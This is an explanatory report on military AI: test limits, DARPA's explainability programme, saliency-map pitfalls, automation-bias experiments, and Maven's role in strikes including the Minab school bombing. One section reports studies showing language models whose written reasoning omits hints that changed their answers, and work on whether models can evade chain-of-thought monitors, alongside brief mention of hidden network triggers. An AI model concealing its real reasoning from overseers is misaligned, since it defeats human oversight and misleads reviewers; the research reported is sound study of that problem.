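Trials with a few dozen cases will usually miss a failure that happens once in a thousand. To be 95% confident that a failure is rarer than that, testers need to run about 3,000 independent cases without seeing it. DASH 2 used roughly 20 test problems. Testers can run thousands of cases cheaply in a simulator, but they will not find a failure caused by something the simulator leaves out, such as cloud.

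Deception is difficult to test because an enemy chooses it after studying the system. Heron's controller always received its opponent's exact position, so Banger could not hide from it or jam its sensors. The DASH 3 tools worked from briefing documents that nobody had tampered with. In the Army's first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used algorithms and satellite images to find an inflatable tank and pass its location to a missile unit, according to Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. Handing over the target took more than 12 hours then and now takes less than a minute. The inflatable tank stood in for a real one in the exercise, but in a war it would be a decoy, and software that labelled it "tank" would help to waste a missile.

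The services have good reason to keep some results secret. If the Air Force published the angle at which a recogniser fails, an enemy could park its launchers at that angle. This does not explain why the DASH 3 figures omitted both the number of plans scored and the results of the unnamed losing tools, since neither would help an enemy much. When officials choose which results to release, the public record probably makes the software look better than it is.

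## Experiments on explanations and on operators' trust

An explanation of each output might help an operator catch a recogniser's mistakes even if the services keep its test results secret or never test it in the conditions of a particular mission. It might also make the mistakes more persuasive. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on civilians doing fairly simple tasks.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

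DARPA formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). It was meant to help intelligence analysts decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and operators decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

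Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three approaches. "Deep explanation" changes the neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or trains a second network to write explanations of the first one's outputs. "Interpretable models" use a method that people can read more easily, such as a list of rules. "Model induction" experiments on the network without changing it. For example, software might cover parts of a picture of a lorry one at a time. If covering the wheels cuts the score for "launcher" from 0.83 to 0.40 and covering the cab changes nothing, the explanation would be that the score depends on the wheels.

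DARPA expected the most accurate methods to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they call "notional", so it does not show measured results.

The evaluation plan compared people who used a system with all, some or none of its explanations, and people who used a standard system that could not produce explanations. The teams were to measure whether users liked the explanations, whether they could predict what the system would do, and whether they did their own task better. The last two measures are more important, because people can like an explanation that does not help them.

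About 12,700 people took part in the studies, according to Turek's DARPA presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. The total covers many separate studies and is weak evidence about soldiers under time pressure.

Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but performed better with them only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to add something. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. They could also make performance worse, because interpreting them took effort.

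*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports an Oregon State University study in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple game where a tank chose which of four areas to attack. Some participants saw maps of what the AI was attending to, some saw bars showing the rewards it expected, some saw both, and some saw neither. After 14 decisions, they wrote down how they thought the AI worked. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. In every group, success at predicting the AI's next move varied widely from one decision to another, and there was no evidence that people improved with practice.

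The team then borrowed the after-action review from the Army. Users said what the AI should do next, watched what it did, described why it did that, and suggested changes. People who followed this procedure found significantly more of the AI's reasoning flaws than people who had the same explanations without it, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. Testers have time to use the procedure, but it is too slow for a gunner who has a few seconds to decide.

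Explanations also helped developers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding triggers that an attacker has hidden in a network, and Turek reports that a person using it did better than the automated systems of the time. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used explanation software to check whether an image recogniser was using the right parts of a picture. The recogniser's accuracy on types of aircraft rose from 87.5% to 88.9%, cutting errors by about a ninth.

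A team led by the company Charles River Analytics reported less encouraging findings in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). The team writes that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often held on to them. It also found that many high-scoring agents trained by reinforcement learning were too brittle to explain. This is a problem for the Air Force's learned flight controllers, because if a controller relies on fragile shortcuts, its actions may have no sensible tactical explanation.

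DARPA's programme was unusual in testing explanations on people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports that only 126 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) included such tests.

### How a saliency map works

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a network's output. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

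saliency of an input = size of (change in output / small change in that input)

For a single neuron with a sigmoid curve, this equals the size of the weight × output × (1 − output). The neuron in the first section had weights of 2 for heat and −1 for foliage, and gave an output of 0.71. Then:

saliency of heat = 2 × 0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 0.41

saliency of foliage = 1 × 0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 0.21

Making the patch hotter by 0.1 would therefore raise the output by about 0.04. Heat affects the output twice as much as foliage here, so the map would show it twice as brightly.

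For a whole image, the software uses backpropagation, as in training, but continues the calculation back to the pixels and does not change the weights. One pass gives a value for every pixel. The software then overlays the image with colours that represent these values.

### Why a convincing map can mislead

Suppose a recogniser labels a lorry "missile launcher" and the map lights up a long tube on the lorry's back. The network might be responding to the tube's shape or only to its shiny surface, perhaps because every launcher in the training pictures had fresh paint. Either kind of network could produce nearly the same map, but only the second would mislabel a lorry carrying a new steel drainpipe. An analyst could not tell from the map which kind was in use, but would probably conclude that the network had recognised a launch tube.

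Sheh and Monteath (2026) write in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that a saliency map identifies which inputs a network used but not how it used them. They add that an explanation produced after the fact may fit the outputs without matching the process behind them, and that users may be unable to tell. They argue that if a military system mistook a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge would also want to know how its training led to the error, since that could suggest where else it would go wrong. Finding out would require records of the training data, which a saliency map of one image cannot supply.

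A map can also leave out the reason for a label. Suppose a network adds up the heat from an engine and an exhaust, caps the total at 1, and reports a vehicle when the total reaches 1. If each source supplies 1, the uncapped total is 2, so cooling either one slightly does not change the output. The simple map would mark neither source, although together they are the whole reason for the label.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which explanation tools can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome. For example, a network might subtract the brightness of the surrounding ground from that of a vehicle to correct for the time of day. The ground would look the same with or without a launcher on it, but the tool would mark it as important.

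Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for a more basic fault in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image recogniser's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that depended on this learning should have changed completely. The simple map described above did change, but maps from some popular refinements, including guided backpropagation, stayed much the same. In a second test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, and some maps still looked reasonable. The faulty methods behaved much like edge detectors, which trace outlines without identifying the object. An analyst might find a neat outline of the lorry convincing, although a network that had learned nothing could produce a similar picture.

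Some saliency maps are still useful despite these results. If a map highlights the snow instead of the tank standing on it, developers have a good reason to test the network on tanks without snow, though an analyst in the field usually cannot run that test.

### Who follows a machine's advice

Experiments on automation bias give people a task, offer them advice that is sometimes wrong, and record whether they change their answers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest in a national-security setting, which involved 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had seven or ten seconds per picture. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters made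 the advice right or wrong at random.

Reliance on AI advice rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. People with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since a little knowledge can make people think they understand AI before they have learned its limits.

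The curve is less certain at the top, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice.

Three years after that survey, in May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These rates include rounds in which the advice was correct, which were about half the total. For rounds with wrong advice, the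 estimates from the paper's statistical model are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of software. That figure is probably far too high. For the cadets, it means 229 of 516 rounds. The advice was correct in only about 258 of the 516, so they would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. But the cadets had scored 77% in practice, so they must often have had the right answer already. Because the study counted advice as followed only when a person switched answers, it probably classed many cadets who agreed with the AI as having rejected its advice.

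The difference in following wrong advice is more believable, but it is hard to attribute to West Point's training in AI. The cadets were much better at identifying aircraft than the civilians, who scored 52% in practice. The analysis adjusts for this, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which an operator misses a target because the software raised no alert. Such errors are the likelier danger with TITAN's filter or a mine recogniser.

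Serving personnel may distrust software more than these results suggest. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias, but warns against relying too much on a single study. An experiment also cannot easily reproduce the fatigue of an operator who has already approved dozens of targets in a shift.

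### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Giving the Israeli participants more detailed information removed the gap between their willingness to approve strikes recommended by humans and by AI. The abstract also describes their evaluations as more thoughtful. But closing the gap would be an improvement only if people approved more of the good recommendations without also approving more of the bad ones.

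A November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separated these effects. Participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw what each type of data suggested and an explanation in plain language.

| | Overall advice only | With detail and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
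| Right response overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The richer display improved the overall result because most of the advice was right. It did so by making people follow the AI more often, and they became no better at telling right advice from wrong. With a less accurate system, the same behaviour would do harm. The Air Force recogniser that Simpson described was right only about 25% of the time from an unfamiliar angle. If people reacted to its advice in the same way, their share of right responses would be:

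overall advice only = (0.25 × 67.8%) + (0.75 × 43.8%) ≈ 49.8%

with detail and explanation = (0.25 × 77.4%) + (0.75 × 35.4%) ≈ 45.9%

Explanations would thus do the most damage in the conditions where operators most need to notice a failure.

Other studies mostly had similar results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring, wrong AI suggestions led people to wrong decisions whether the suggestions came as bare labels, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Experienced tutors were wrong 66% of the time when they saw a wrong label, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. When the AI gave only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly, so plausible reasoning may have cancelled the benefit of expertise.

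This seems to contradict DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The results may depend on whether the explanation gives people something they can check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced overreliance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In another study it cites, explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources helped people accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. For a targeting system, the equivalent of a link might be the original radar image and the time a satellite took it. An analyst can check these against other evidence more easily than they can check a paragraph on why the target looks like a launcher.

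Some users may also pay little attention to explanations. In experiments at the National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when the advice was more explainable. However, people who rated themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

### Whether a language model's stated reasoning is the real one

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which resembles the explanation DARPA wanted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning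 mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

A staff officer might tell a model that the general prefers the northern of three landing sites, then ask it to rank them. The model could put the northern site first and give plausible reasons about tides and roads, without mentioning the general's preference. A reviewer could find every stated reason correct and still not know why the model ranked that site first.

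In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the team asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. The answer was right, but the explanation described how a person would do the sum and did not match the model's own computation.

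Stated reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated earlier experiments but made the hints harder, so that the models could use them only by working through several steps (*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, 2025). The models wrote those steps down, and a monitor could detect them. A long fuel calculation may therefore be easier to check from the text than a quick judgement about which target matters most. All of these experiments used models that are now well out of date, so the percentages may not apply to the models on GenAI.mil.

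### The Army's request of March 2026

Five years after DARPA's programme ended, the Army was still looking for ways to explain AI models' outputs. In March 2026 its Armaments Center, one of the two laboratories behind ATLAS, asked industry for research on checking and protecting AI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026) reports that, according to the center's researchers, users often cannot see how a model reached a decision. The researchers want to know why a model produces a particular output, and how confident they can be in that reason.

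The same request seeks ways to certify AI software "without being hindered by a lack of traceability". Traceability here means the ability to follow a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and then to the function they perform. An inspector can do this with conventional software, where a rule that a gun must not point at its own crew might correspond to 20 lines that someone can read and test. A neural network has no such lines for "recognise a tank". The Army can still keep records of the network's training data, version and test results. The request also asks how to certify that datasets are complete, which would require such records.

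The center wants a new acceptance standard, measures of whether a system meets its requirements, and a list of all the ways it could fail. Listing every possible failure is very ambitious for a neural network, because nobody can list every image it might be given. Companies can submit proposals until March 2031.

### Testing in place of explanation

Some people think the services should worry less about explanations and more about tests. A ship's crew would be safer with a recogniser that found 990 of 1,000 mines in realistic trials and explained nothing than with one that found 900 and highlighted each of them. People often cannot explain their own quick judgements either, yet navies still rely on experienced sonar operators. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair a system. He thinks they help operators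 less than good teamwork between person and machine does, and may even create a false sense that mistakes are unlikely.

The evidence on wrong advice supports much of this argument. But a test gives an average, and an operator has to decide about one case. If a recogniser is right 95% of the time, the operator still has to work out whether a particular alert is wrong. The average also holds only for conditions like those in the test, so an assurance case (a structured argument that a system can be trusted in stated conditions) would have to specify those conditions.

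Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Operators of a more accurate recogniser may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

Operators also have to know what the tests covered. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than the other, and the cadets had only the label to go on. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of well-judged trust, and it might be in service. But a soldier using a model from the Army's armory that another unit has since adapted might also have only the label to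 go on.

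## What use in war has shown

In combat, tired and hurried people use targeting software on targets that an enemy has tried to hide, and a mistake can kill. Project Maven has the longest public record of such use. US forces first used its image-recognition software in war in December 2017. Most of this record comes from journalists, anonymous officials and groups that count civilian deaths, because the military rarely publishes what its software did in a particular strike.

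### From drone video to a targeting platform

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Maven with a memo on 26 April 2017. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, so he wanted software to pick out vehicles, people and other objects. The project began with about $70 million. By December, people had labelled about 150,000 images to train the first models, and analysts were using the models against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Models trained on thousands of hours of local drone footage reached a base in Somalia the same month, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that draws on Katrina Manson's book about the project.

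Google worked on Maven's early software but left in 2018 after employees protested against helping to select targets. Palantir replaced it, and its Maven Smart System now shows data from many sensors on one map. "Maven" has since meant both the recognition models and the platform. A report that a unit used Maven in a strike may therefore mean that a network detected the target, or only that staff managed the target on Palantir's map.

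The Pentagon's intelligence office started the project, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over much of it in 2023, and by 2024 the agency was running it jointly with the CDAO. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven Smart System contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the agency's share moved to the CDAO within 30 days and made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir.

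The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has been the main tester of Maven, through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. In 2022 its commander, Michael Kurilla, took over US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, and brought the approach with him. By 2024 Central Command had about 13,000 Maven accounts, but only about 2,500 people logged in at least a few times a week. Palantir said in 2025 that nearly every joint combatant command was using the platform. By March 2026 the platform had close to 25,000 US users.

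The software also changes quickly. During one deployment in Europe, developers made 62 updates in ten months, or about one every five days. As with the Navy's mine recognisers, investigators would need to know which version was in use.

### How a target moves through Maven

The military calls the sequence from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". It might begin when an image-recognition network finds a missile launcher beside a road in a satellite image and marks it with a yellow box on a map. Blue boxes on the same map mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

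The platform then combines the detection with other data, such as radar tracks, intercepted signals and older intelligence reports. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. An intercepted radio call from the launcher's crew would confirm the detection, but matching entries in two databases would count as only one source if both had copied the same ten-year-old report.

Next, someone nominates the launcher as a target. Many targets never go through detection, because staff take the locations of fixed sites such as bases from existing databases. The platform can help rank the nominations, and a tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender suggests which aircraft and munitions to assign to each target.

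An operator approves or rejects the target on a screen called the Target Workbench, which can send an approved target directly to the unit that will fire. When Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, demonstrated target selection in 2026, he described it as "Left click, right click, left click." For planned strikes, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders are also supposed to review the target. One senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Forty-five seconds may be enough to confirm a launcher that two sensors have just seen, but it is not enough to find out whether a building has changed hands in the past decade, so someone must check that beforehand.

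A useful record of a strike would link the weapon and its coordinates to the data on the operator's screen, the software version and the person who approved the target. Central Command's answers about its strikes in February 2024 suggest that it either had no such record or could not easily search it.

### The strikes of February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. They hit more than 85 targets with more than 125 precision munitions, according to Central Command figures in *Iraqi PMF official killed in US strikes* (Dri, 2024). That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped find the targets: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats."

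One strike, in the Iraqi border town of al-Qaim, led to the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Some accounts call him the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted strike. The claim comes from a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm. In *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars wrote only that the investigation "appeared" to have found the first case.

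There is good evidence that the military acknowledged al-Rawi's death. A Pentagon review admitted one civilian casualty in the strikes, and Airwars obtained a condolence letter to his brother, dated 29 January 2025. The letter did not mention how al-Rawi died or whether AI had helped select the target.

The evidence that AI helped to select this particular target is much weaker. A spokesperson for the US-led operation in Iraq first told Airwars that there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. The first answer means little unless the investigators looked for AI. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, and none examined the technology used to choose the target.

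The second answer is strange because al-Qaim was one of the places hit that night. If Moore meant that algorithms supported every strike, they supported the one there. If she meant only some strikes, Central Command would need a list to identify them, and it apparently did not have one readily available.

It is also unclear exactly how al-Rawi died. His brother told Airwars that a strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. But shortly after the strikes, Tawfeeq reported in *‘We hold the US responsible,’ says brother of Iraqi student killed* that the family blamed a secondary explosion at houses where a militia stored weapons. A separate Airwars casualty assessment, citing US forces, also mentions a secondary explosion. If this account is right, a recogniser that marked those houses as a weapons store would have been correct, and the error would have been in judging what might explode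 and who was nearby.

The word "first" applies at most to acknowledged deaths. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were driving home from an olive press, but the military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Here too the software may have detected the vehicle correctly, but the commander had little time to judge who was inside.

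Shabibi also examines US strikes in Somalia and finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm there. The article's headline goes further, saying civilian harm increased when AI arrived. That does not show AI was the cause, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. Separating the two effects would require knowing which strikes used Maven, which the military keeps secret.

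After the 2024 strikes, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. This could help future investigators if the disclosure stays with the information when an analyst copies it into a target file.

### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. People could spend longer than that on each target because many staff worked at once and had drawn up lists beforehand. But officials involved in a later Pentagon inquiry said Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

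By the White House's count, the military hit over 13,000 targets in the war's first 38 days. There is no public figure for how many of those targets were what the military believed them to be. Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If 1% of 1,000 target records were badly out of date and reviewers caught nine in ten of those, one wrong target would remain on the first day's list.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude, the language model in Maven, did. It ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Sources quoted by the New York Times described a smaller role, identifying "points of interest" for intelligence officers, according to Futurism's *US Military Investigating Whether AI Was Involved in Bombing Elementary School*. In the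 first account, the model influences which targets officers see first and the legal case for striking them, while in the second, officers decide what the points mean.

Stanley later said that the military had also used a version of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, through Maven in strikes on 2,000 targets over 96 hours. By then the military was phasing out Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the model.

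Admiral Brad Cooper, who succeeded Kurilla at Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information and that humans made the final decisions on what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The provincial governor told an Iranian news agency that the strike came at about 10:45, roughly an hour after the bombing began (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds.

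Counts of the dead vary. The most detailed, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, 156 people in all. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that was once part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and years of online activity, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, so it could be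 found without secret intelligence.

According to preliminary findings in March, Central Command had meant to hit the Guard facility and had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence (KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). In September, officials involved in the full inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that several failures together, rather than any single decision, caused the strike.

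The oldest error was in the records. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and noted this in a digital tool that did not feed the official target database, MIDB. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late, The Decoder reports. The official record therefore still described the school site as a Guard facility. Staff loaded it into Maven with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day.

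Haste increased the risk from the old record. Senior commanders approved strikes despite warnings in the Pentagon's targeting systems that some Iranian records needed checking, according to CNN reporting summarised in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Analysts had updated records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.

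The officials also blamed overreliance on Maven. Some Central Command staff expected the platform to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, for reasons that are unclear. This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the systems did carry warnings. The warnings may have been in the databases but not shown on Maven's screens, which would be a fault in how the systems were connected. Or commanders may have seen the warnings when their staff did not, which would be a failure of command.

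Finally, fewer people were checking for civilians because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no member of that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake, though such reviews include mapping the civilians around a target.

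### What the companies said

A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that neither the quality of the data nor the job of spotting faults in the intelligence was the company's responsibility, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to expect more from tools like Maven than the contracts promise.

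After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests such a check was technically possible before the strike, though it does not show that Palantir had agreed to provide one.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Anthropic supplied the model, and the strike was the most closely examined of the war.

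### The state of the official inquiry

Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. But the school was fenced off and had its own entrance, so that description fits it poorly even if the Guard kept missiles next door. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

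By then the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for several months, officials said. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff they intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It was still unpublished on 27 November, ABC Color reports, and Washington had not formally accepted responsibility.

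A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. The House deadline has a weakness, because the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

### Whether AI caused the error

There is good evidence that US forces were using AI when they chose their targets in Iran and that the Minab record passed through Maven, but this does not establish whether AI caused the mistake. Former officials told Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were at fault, and Military Times summarises their argument as one about stale data that people had curated. Officials also told the New York Times that the strike was "human error" regardless of how the military had selected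 the target.

That may be right about responsibility, but it leaves open what the software contributed. A planner working on paper from the same database could have put the same school on the list. In that case Maven would not have introduced the error, though it might have left reviewers less time to find it. The software would have played a larger part if it had moved the site up the list, dropped a warning or produced a confident summary that discouraged further checks.

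Investigators could decide between these possibilities with records that the Pentagon may already have:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| History of the target's database entry | Whether the site came from an old record or a new detection |
| Log of how Maven ranked the site | Whether software raised its priority, and from what data |
| Copies of the screens that staff and commanders saw | Whether the record's age and the warnings were visible |
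| Inputs and outputs of any language model | Whether Claude ranked, summarised or justified this target |
| Approval log with names and times | Who approved the strike and how long they spent on it |
| Software and model versions | Whether investigators can repeat the process with the same data |
| Contracts and training material | Whether anyone had told staff that Maven would catch stale data |

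The first two matter most. If a person made the entry years ago, and planners decided to hit every Guard naval site before Maven ranked anything, the software did not choose the school. If Maven picked it from a much longer list, the reasons for its high rank would be central. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school and whether a human had verified it. Both answers could be in these records.

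AI is more clearly linked to an error in another case from the spring of 2026. CNN reported in September that a special operations intelligence report, written partly with AI, had wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation to intercept the ship when somebody went back to the evidence and found that the report was wrong. The false claim was in a document that AI had helped to write, whereas at Minab an old record went into the software.

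### Agent Network

The Pentagon also wants AI to propose how to act on intelligence. Its January 2026 AI strategy included Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) for planning campaigns and managing battles. As described in June 2026, Agent Network is meant to turn intelligence into options for commanders, who are supposed to make the decisions. If commanders use it that way, it would be a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. No test results appear to be public.

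A commander choosing between options has less control than this division of labour suggests. If the software offers three plans for disabling a naval base, and all three rely on the same old record of its buildings, the commander could reject two, consider the third carefully, and still hit a school because the record is out of date.

Plans also combine many decisions into one. If a plan contains 50 targets and each has an independent 1% chance of being badly out of date, the chance at least one is badly out of date is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The commander's approval would be a check on those errors only if the plan showed the source and date of the evidence for each target and someone had time to look at all 50.

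## Rules on human judgment and the approval of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, did not require special approval for Maven's role in the Minab strike, and would not require it for Agent Network as long as commanders make the decisions. The directive covers weapons, and its strictest rules apply only to those that can choose a target without an operator.

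The latest public version of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 original. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the automation-bias experiments, handled the revision as a Pentagon official. Breaking Defense reported that he called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

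### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets with no further action from an operator. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which can attack without a person's input but can be stopped by one. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon as it nears the target.

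The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the categories therefore depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the software is. For example, the Navy's Phalanx gun is autonomous in its automatic mode, even though it follows hand-written rules. A drone with a large neural network is semi-autonomous if an operator chooses each target.

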